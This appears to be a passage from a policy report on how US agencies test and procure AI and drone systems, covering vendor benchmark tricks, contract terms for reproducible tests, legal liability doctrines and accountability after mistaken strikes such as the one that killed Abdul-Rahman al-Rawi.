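| Get enough detail from the vendor's tests to verify or reproduce them | Required if practicable, when the vendor does the testing |
| Describe the vendor's testing procedures in the contract | Required |
| Make each new version meet a performance standard, or return to the old one | Encouraged |
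| Get notice before the vendor adds new AI features | For the agency to consider |

The memorandum gives a civilian agency a sound basis for checking a vendor's first result, but a weaker one for checking updates. An agency could test a model thoroughly in January and receive a different one in March without warning, unless it had chosen to ask for notice.

The memorandum doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI bought as a component of a national security system. Maven is probably exempt on both grounds, because it is military targeting software and the office GAO interviewed about it belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The memorandum covers purchases solicited on or after 30 September 2025, months after the last agreement in GAO's sample, so the FEMA and Maven cases don't show whether the rules work.

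GSA's draft clause from early 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went further. It would have let the government run its own automated tests on a working system at any time, using tools supplied by the vendor, and keep the test questions secret. Vendors would also have had to make a reasonable effort to offer each major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days before replacing it, or 15 days for a minor version. GSA issued the final clause in September, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final version applies to fewer purchases than a June draft would have, but it still overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's commercial agreements (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*).

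### The Pentagon's October templates

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued three templates for buying language models on 20 October 2026. One helps the requesting office choose which documents to ask for, another lists what bidders need to submit, and the third provides contract wording. The templates carry out a 2025 order in which President Trump required federal language models to be truthful and free of ideological bias.

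The disclosures come from OMB's December 2025 memorandum on that order. At a minimum, a vendor must be asked for four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses
- a "card" summarising the model, system or data, which often includes benchmark scores and known risks
- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that break the rules

For some uses, officials can also ask how the vendor trained the model, what hidden instructions it gives the model, what its filters block, and how it tested for bias. They can request accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions, which would help a command that has to work from conflicting reports.

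A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Pentagon treats the rules as material contract terms, so it has grounds to act if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Officials can adjust the wording to the risk of each purchase. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reports concerns that the broad language could lead to uneven enforcement and discourage smaller companies from bidding.

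The Pentagon would learn much more about a model from these disclosures than from a sales presentation. But an officer can't check a benchmark score of 88% from the card alone, and OMB's list doesn't include the test questions or the scoring software. The list also concentrates on truthfulness and neutrality, and a model can be truthful and politically neutral but still leave half the important facts out of a battle plan.

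In his January strategy, Hegseth had already ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying models. A commentator quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* calls the criterion undefined and argues that the strategy's "any lawful use" clause shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. If so, the government needs better evidence than before, because it will have fewer grounds to blame the vendor when a use goes wrong.

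### What vendors know that buyers don't

Vendors usually have far more evidence than their customers. A company has seen its system fail many times, knows which inputs cause errors, and has built the tools to run and score tests. Agencies often can't match this. All five agencies in GAO's review said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers, and VA officials struggled to write good criteria for comparing bids. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist. An agency that ignored the vendor's work and built its own test from scratch could easily spend months on it and end up with a worse one.

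Vendors also have a reputation to protect. If a company's drones keep crashing, the crews will notice and the army may buy from someone else. Reputation is a much weaker check when failures are hard to see. A missed tank may leave no record, and secret test results can't harm a company's public reputation. Punishment can also come too late to protect the first customers, as it did for schools that had signed contracts with Evolv before regulators challenged its advertising.

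### How an honest score can mislead

A vendor can mislead a buyer with accurate numbers, most simply by choosing favourable test conditions. For example, FEMA's damage-assessment vendor could have reported an accurate score for the regions in its training images, but FEMA would have learned little from it about how well the system worked in other parts of the country.

The scoring rule can matter just as much. Suppose a language model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. If the vendor gives it five tries at each question and counts any right answer as a pass, it will score about 99%, assuming the tries are independent. An officer who asks each question once will get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

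Leaving out failed trials can have a similar effect. If a drone hits its target half the time and its maker holds five demonstrations of ten flights each, there is a 61% chance that at least one demonstration will end with seven or more hits. The maker can then publish that result and leave out the other four.

Government buyers often can't rerun a vendor's tests to check the results. War on the Rocks calls the Pentagon's reliance on vendors' benchmarks "rent-a-bench". If a vendor's score rises from 80% to 90%, the model may have improved, or the vendor may have made the test easier or trained the model on the answers. The Pentagon can't tell which without the old test and both versions of the model.

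### Small trials, separate testers and fly-offs

Some government buyers already compare products themselves. Maven's managers tested software from several vendors under fairly small contracts before committing to larger ones. GSA runs a common set of tests on leading language models for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies. The results help it decide whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. Testing costs money before the agency has anything to field, but it can prevent a much larger mistake.

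An agency can also pay another company to do the testing. Project Linchpin, the Army's effort to build shared infrastructure for AI, has a contract for test and evaluation services. This is sensible because a separate tester doesn't lose a sale when a model fails. However, the tester will want its contract renewed, perhaps by the same programme office that is eager to field the model. The Army could reduce this pressure by paying for completed tests whatever their results, barring the tester from selling competing software, and sending every report to someone outside the programme office. The contract for the model also has to give the tester access to it. GAO mentions the Linchpin contract only briefly and reports no results from it, so the contract isn't yet evidence of how well the arrangement works.

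In a fly-off, companies bring their drones to the same range, and the government sets the tasks and keeps the score. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance events of 2026 are an example. A fly-off lets the government compare drones under similar conditions and see their failures as well as their hits. It is especially useful for cheap drones, since an army can afford to lose many of them.

The worse drone can win a small fly-off by chance. Suppose one drone hits its target 70% of the time and another 50%. If each flies ten times, there is about a 24% chance that the worse drone will match or beat the better one. With 50 flights each, the chance falls to about 2%. Companies may also tune their drones to the announced tasks or bring samples that are better than what the factory will deliver. To guard against this, the government can keep some tasks secret until the day of the test and later repeat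 it with drones picked at random from the production line. Even the best drone in a fly-off may not be good enough for a war with heavier jamming.

### Contract terms that would make a claim repeatable

Suppose a vendor says its software finds 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless pictures, as the tank classifier did in its test on 1,000 pictures. The following terms would let an army reproduce that result and then test whether it holds in other conditions. They don't require the vendor to hand over the model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work). OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding weights from language-model vendors where possible.

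1. The contract states the claim in full: 90 of 100 tanks found and 45 false alarms in 900 other pictures, with the sensor, viewing angles, terrain, season and weather. For a drone, it would also count every launch, including flights that the crew abandoned.
2. The vendor identifies the exact version it tested and keeps it available for an agreed period. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the software file, will reveal whether anyone has changed it.
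3. The vendor supplies the test pictures, the correct labels and the rules its staff used for labelling. If it considers the pictures a trade secret, an independent laboratory can hold them and run the test.
4. The vendor also supplies the scoring software and all the settings, including the confidence level that triggers an alarm. For a language model, these would include the exact wording of each question and the number of attempts allowed.
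5. The vendor lists every test it ran on that version, including the failures, and explains any results it left out.
6. The army's testers, or a company they choose, get the time and access to run the software on the equipment that troops will use. The vendor can answer questions but can't adjust anything during the test, and it charges no extra licence fee for test runs.
7. The army can also test the software on its own pictures, which the vendor never sees. It would include snow, camouflage nets and decoys if the vendor's set had none.
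8. Both sides agree in advance how close the results must be. On the original pictures, the same version should find almost exactly the same tanks. On new pictures from the same conditions, results will vary by chance. With 100 tanks in each test, a fall from 90% to 82% could still be bad luck, but with 1,000 in each, a score below about 87% would suggest that the claim was too high.
9. The vendor gives notice of every update and keeps the old version running while the army repeats the tests. If the new version does worse, the army can stay with the old one.
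10. The army owns its results and can share them with other agencies and the Pentagon's testing office. If the software fails, the army can withhold payment until the vendor fixes it, or leave with its data in a format that another company's software can read.

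## Who answers when a system fails?

Suppose a target recognition system that has passed its tests flags a farmer's pickup as a rocket launcher because of the irrigation pipes on the back. The operator has 30 seconds to look, sees what could be launch tubes, and agrees. The commander approves a strike, which kills the farmer and his two sons. Investigators later learn that the maker's training images included almost no farm vehicles, that government testers used a range with none, and that a purchasing official skipped a second round of tests to meet a delivery date.

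In this hypothetical case, the maker, tester, purchasing official, commander and operator all contributed to the deaths, but quite possibly none of them would pay damages or face punishment under American law. The reasons differ for each, and many depend on what the tests covered and who knew the results.

### The maker's defence

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the maker, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards and that water pressure had held it shut. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor isn't liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

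1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about any dangers that it knew of and the government didn't.

The Court wanted to protect government officers' design choices, such as accepting less safety for better combat performance. It added the duty to warn because the defence would otherwise give makers a reason not to disclose dangers.

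The "reasonably precise specifications" test is easy to apply to a hatch, because an officer can see from a drawing which way it opens. It is harder to apply to a classifier that confuses pipes with launch tubes, since nobody designed that error and it appears in no specification. The government might specify a level of performance, such as finding 90% of launchers with a 5% false-alarm rate, but that is probably too loose to qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, gave the example of an air conditioner. If the government specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the maker to add a safety feature, because the government never chose to leave it out. He reasoned similarly about helicopters that an official orders from stock by model number. Ordering a commercial AI model by name and version seems much the same, so the Pentagon's preference for commercial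 products may leave their makers with weaker protection than they expect.

The maker would have a better defence if officials had studied the training pictures, noticed the missing farm vehicles and accepted the model anyway. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), a federal appeals court held that a government signature without a real review doesn't count as approval. A serious government test can therefore help protect the maker from liability, as well as making the system safer for troops.

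The second condition, that the product conformed to its specifications, is hard to apply to statistical software. The maker could say that the contract allowed a 5% false-alarm rate and the pickup was one of those false alarms, so the model conformed. The family could reply that the government had accepted that rate on a test range, not in farming country. A judge would find little guidance in *Boyle* for choosing between these arguments, and a contract that stated the test conditions would help a great deal.

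The duty to warn covers only dangers the maker knows about. A company that never tested its model on farm vehicles has no failures with them to report, so the rule gives it a small incentive not to test. The buyer can reduce that incentive by requiring a list of the conditions the company didn't test.

### Soldiers and victims of combat

Boyle's father couldn't win damages from the government. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), courts have barred claims against it for injuries service members suffer in the course of their service. If soldiers had died because the recogniser misidentified an American truck, their families could have sued only the maker, which would have relied on *Boyle* as a defence.

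The farmer's family would be in a worse position. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not for claims that arise in a foreign country or from wartime combat. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected all their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It reasoned that in wartime nobody owes a duty of care to the people the military uses force against, even by mistake, so the result didn't depend on whether Aegis had worked.

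In a 1996 settlement with Iran's government, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims. If no government is willing to take up a family's case, the family may get a voluntary condolence payment or nothing.

### The tester and the purchasing official

When a federal employee is negligent at work, the law generally makes the government the defendant in the employee's place. But the government is immune from claims over decisions that involve policy judgement, and deciding how much to test a weapon before fielding it is close to a textbook example.

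An official who breaks a specific, binding rule gets no such protection. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that regulators had licensed it without receiving the test data the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead.

Under *Berkovitz*, a victim's ability to sue can depend on whether a testing requirement was binding, at least for accidents inside the United States. If a counter-drone laser injured an American near the border after officials skipped a test required by a binding manual, the victim might have a claim. The officials would have broken no rule if the manual was only advisory or if Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board had waived the requirement. A waiver meant to speed up fielding could therefore also remove a victim's grounds for suing.

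### Security products and false test claims

Makers of weapons detectors have a separate protection, the SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 because companies feared that a single terrorist attack could bankrupt them. The Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as anti-terrorism technology, as it has Evolv's gates. Designation limits the seller's liability to the amount of insurance the department requires and rules out punitive damages. A second level, certification, adds a presumption that the government-contractor defence applies. A victim can overcome that presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in the company's application.

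The Act covers only claims arising from an act of terrorism, and the homeland security secretary decides whether an event qualifies. It would not protect a maker from a claim by a pupil whom police handcuffed after a false alarm. It could protect a maker whose gate failed to detect a terrorist's rifle at a stadium. Customers care most about this kind of failure, which trials measure less well than any other.

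A company that lied about its tests would face liability under the False Claims Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by refusing to read its own test logs. An employee can sue on the government's behalf and normally keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

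Selective reporting is harder to punish than invented results. If the contract required results from every flight and the maker reported only the best ten, the maker made a false statement, but the same report might be lawful if the contract required only "demonstration results". The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government keeps paying after it learns the truth, that is strong evidence that the falsehood wasn't material. The case could therefore fail if a programme office learns of a bad test and keeps buying.

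Secrecy can also end a case. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at the defence company TRW, alleged in the 1990s that the company had overstated how well its missile-defence software distinguished warheads from decoys. A court dismissed her suit in 2003 after the government invoked state secrets, so no jury decided whether she was right. Even a successful suit under the Act pays only the government and the whistleblower, so the farmer's relatives would get nothing.

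### What weapons lawyers and commanders need from a test

States have duties under international law even when no one can sue them. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Government lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target.

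A lawyer can answer the last question for a rifle with a few facts about its accuracy. For the recogniser, she needs to know how often it flags civilian vehicles in the places where the army expects to fight. She can't know this if the tests left out vehicles such as farm trucks. She could approve the software only for open desert, which is sensible as long as the commander knows about the limit. She may also never get to review the software, because a program that only draws boxes on an analyst's screen may not count as a weapon. If the model is retrained after a review, that review is poor evidence that the new version is lawful.

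Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for war crimes by subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to the pickup case. Software can't commit a crime, and an operator who honestly mistook pipes for launch tubes probably hasn't committed one either, because war crimes usually require intent. Courts and scholars disagree about whether recklessness can be enough.

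The commander still has a direct duty to take feasible precautions, including checking that the target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported use of outdated intelligence in the Minab school strike shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A breach of this duty can make the state responsible even if no individual is criminally liable.

A strike in Kabul in August 2021 resembled the pickup case. American forces watched a man load containers of water into a white Toyota, mistook him for a bomber and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. People made those mistakes without an AI recogniser, so the lack of punishment isn't unique to AI.

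AI changes the evidence about what a commander should have known. The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A report that the recogniser is 95% accurate makes it more reasonable to rely on its labels, even if the testers worked in easy conditions, and so can excuse the people who relied on them. But if logs showed that the software had wrongly flagged 12 farm trucks that month and the commander kept using it unchanged, a prosecutor would have a much stronger argument.

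### The responsibility gap

People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for it because that person can predict and control what it does. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine's behaviour comes from what it has learned, nobody may have enough control to deserve the blame. He concluded that society must then either give up such machines or accept what he called a responsibility gap.

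Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thinks a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he rejected each candidate. If the programmers told the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the army accepted the risk. Blaming the commander is unfair if the weapon really chose its own target, and punishing the weapon makes no sense. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

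M. C. Elish, an anthropologist, worries more about blame falling on the wrong person. In a 2019 article she set out her idea of the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest, even if they had little control.

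A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits her argument. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but kept changing how it classified her, and Uber hadn't designed it to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, whom investigators found distracted by her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been careless, but she wasn't responsible for the software's design. The operator with 30 seconds to judge a pickup is subject to automation bias and could end up with most of the blame without having been careless.

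Other philosophers reply that the people who chose to deploy the machine are responsible. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that military and civilian leaders share responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions because they decide where, when and under what limits it operates.

Test evidence makes this reply much stronger. If testers find that one in 100 vehicles the recogniser labels as launchers is civilian, an army that strikes 1,000 of them on the label alone should expect about ten wrong strikes. The general who approves the campaign can predict roughly how many strikes will be wrong, though not which ones, and can decide to add reviewers, narrow the area or wait. That is enough control to deserve blame. If nobody has measured the error rate in those conditions, the general is responsible for going ahead without that measurement. Matthias is right that single errors can surprise everyone,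 but a person still decides to accept them.

Responsibility is harder to assign when dozens of people each make a small part of the decision. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound in Minab would probably have been on a target list that the United States had built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and reviewers would have looked at the targets again in the final day or two. Each person could reasonably have assumed that somebody else had checked what the building was. Armies could avoid much of this problem by having one named official accept the known error rate and the untested conditions in writing before a system is fielded.

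### Responsibility inside the Pentagon

It isn't obvious which official would answer for a system's failure. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, told a May 2025 hearing that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

GAO examined who is responsible for AI policy at the Pentagon in its review of 14 October 2026. The Chief Digital and AI Officer leads policy on what the Pentagon calls Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The armed services and defence agencies must carry out the policy and find their own staff for it. The AI officer reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, but the post now comes under the research and engineering office, which also runs the board that waives barriers to fast fielding.

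The policy's 2022 plan contains 64 lines of effort, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The division that supports the work had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the services didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased.

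In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Seven said monitoring would continue after deployment and three didn't know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four of the ten said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI. The projects were hand-picked, so they can't represent the 378 AI uses the Pentagon has counted. Not knowing is also more excusable for an official working on an early prototype than for one whose system is already in use. The survey doesn't show that monitoring took place, only that seven officials expected it to.

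The tenets have little force in any case, because an official who ignores them breaks no binding instruction. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report KJZZ carried. Some officials may also be unable to follow the tenets, because a service can't knowingly accept a risk if the vendor won't disclose what the model was trained on. An Air Force response to the survey said that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

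The Pentagon agreed by email to GAO's two recommendations, to write a charter for the council and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, but eight days is too short a time to fault it for that. The delay on two older recommendations is more worrying. GAO had already asked the Pentagon to define which organisations are responsible for particular kinds of AI collaboration, and to assign someone to identify its AI workforce. Both requests remain open, ExecutiveGov reports, and GAO now wants Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to act on them.

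### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan killed three Americans. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had helped select the target.

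The military has acknowledged the death. In late 2024 it said that two civilian deaths were "more likely than not", according to The Independent's account in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that this admission left unclear whether the two had died in Iraq or in a strike in Syria the same day. In January 2025 an Air Force general signed a condolence letter to al-Rawi's brother, but the letter didn't describe the strike or say whether anyone would be held accountable. A Pentagon report that July confirmed that the strike had killed one man and that officials had contacted his family. The brother says the family received no payment from the United States, and Central Command declined to comment on that.

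The military had also acknowledged using AI in the operation. That month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify targets. She said, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," but didn't discuss the parked car.

When Airwars asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. Airwars calls the two answers apparently contradictory, but both could be true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, and none examined the technology behind the choice of target. If this investigation didn't either,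 its finding is very weak evidence that people chose the target without AI.

AI's part in al-Rawi's death therefore remains unproven. Maven may have misidentified an ordinary car as a military target, which would be a recognition failure. Or it may have correctly flagged a militia's car and people then failed to notice a student beside it, in which case even perfect recognition software would not have saved him. A third possibility is that analysts found the car without Maven. One local source listed al-Rawi among a militia brigade's martyrs, but most sources said he belonged to no armed group, and the United States has accepted that he was a civilian.

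That November, Namir Shabibi, who worked on the Airwars investigation, went further in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), reporting no evidence for advocates' claim that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair challenge, but a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't show that AI caused it. Deaths can also rise because there are more strikes or because commanders accept more risk. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar strikes with and without AI, which they can't do if the military can't tell which strikes used it.

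### The records an inquiry would need

Good records would let investigators trace the mistaken strike on the pickup in days.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Full test reports, including failures and untested conditions | Whether anyone had checked for errors on farm vehicles |
| The exact model version and alarm threshold in use | Whether troops had the version that passed |
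| The image, label, confidence score and time of each alert | What the software reported about the pickup |
| The reviewer's log, with time spent and other sources opened | Whether the operator had a real chance to catch the error |
| The target database's history of changes | Whether somebody had already recorded that the site was civilian |
| Signed approvals and waivers | Who accepted which risk |
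| Earlier error reports from the field | What the commander had reason to know |

The model and the image are especially useful together because investigators can use them to run the software again. They could erase the pipes from the image to see whether the label changes, and try the original image on the version that passed the tests. For a language model, they would also need the exact question, the attached documents and the settings, and they would have to repeat the run many times because its answers vary.

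Storing an image and a log entry for each strike takes little space. At five megabytes per strike, the 13,000 strikes reported in the Iran campaign would need 65 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Full video would need far more, as would records of every rejected target. Investigators need the records of rejected targets to judge whether the review was more than a formality.

Part of such a system already exists. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, has a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The disclosure would help an inquiry only if it stayed attached as the intelligence moved into a target file and then into the record of the strike. Much of this material would have to stay secret, but an inspector general could examine it and publish the conclusions. The testing office could do the same if it still has enough staff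 after its cuts.

Investigations may also start late. Al-Rawi's family received their letter almost a year after he died, and journalists were asking about Maven's role a year after that. By then, a vendor that releases a new model every few months could have deleted the one in use that night. The Pentagon's contracts would have to require vendors to keep for several years every version that troops have used, and to keep it longer once anyone reports a civilian death.
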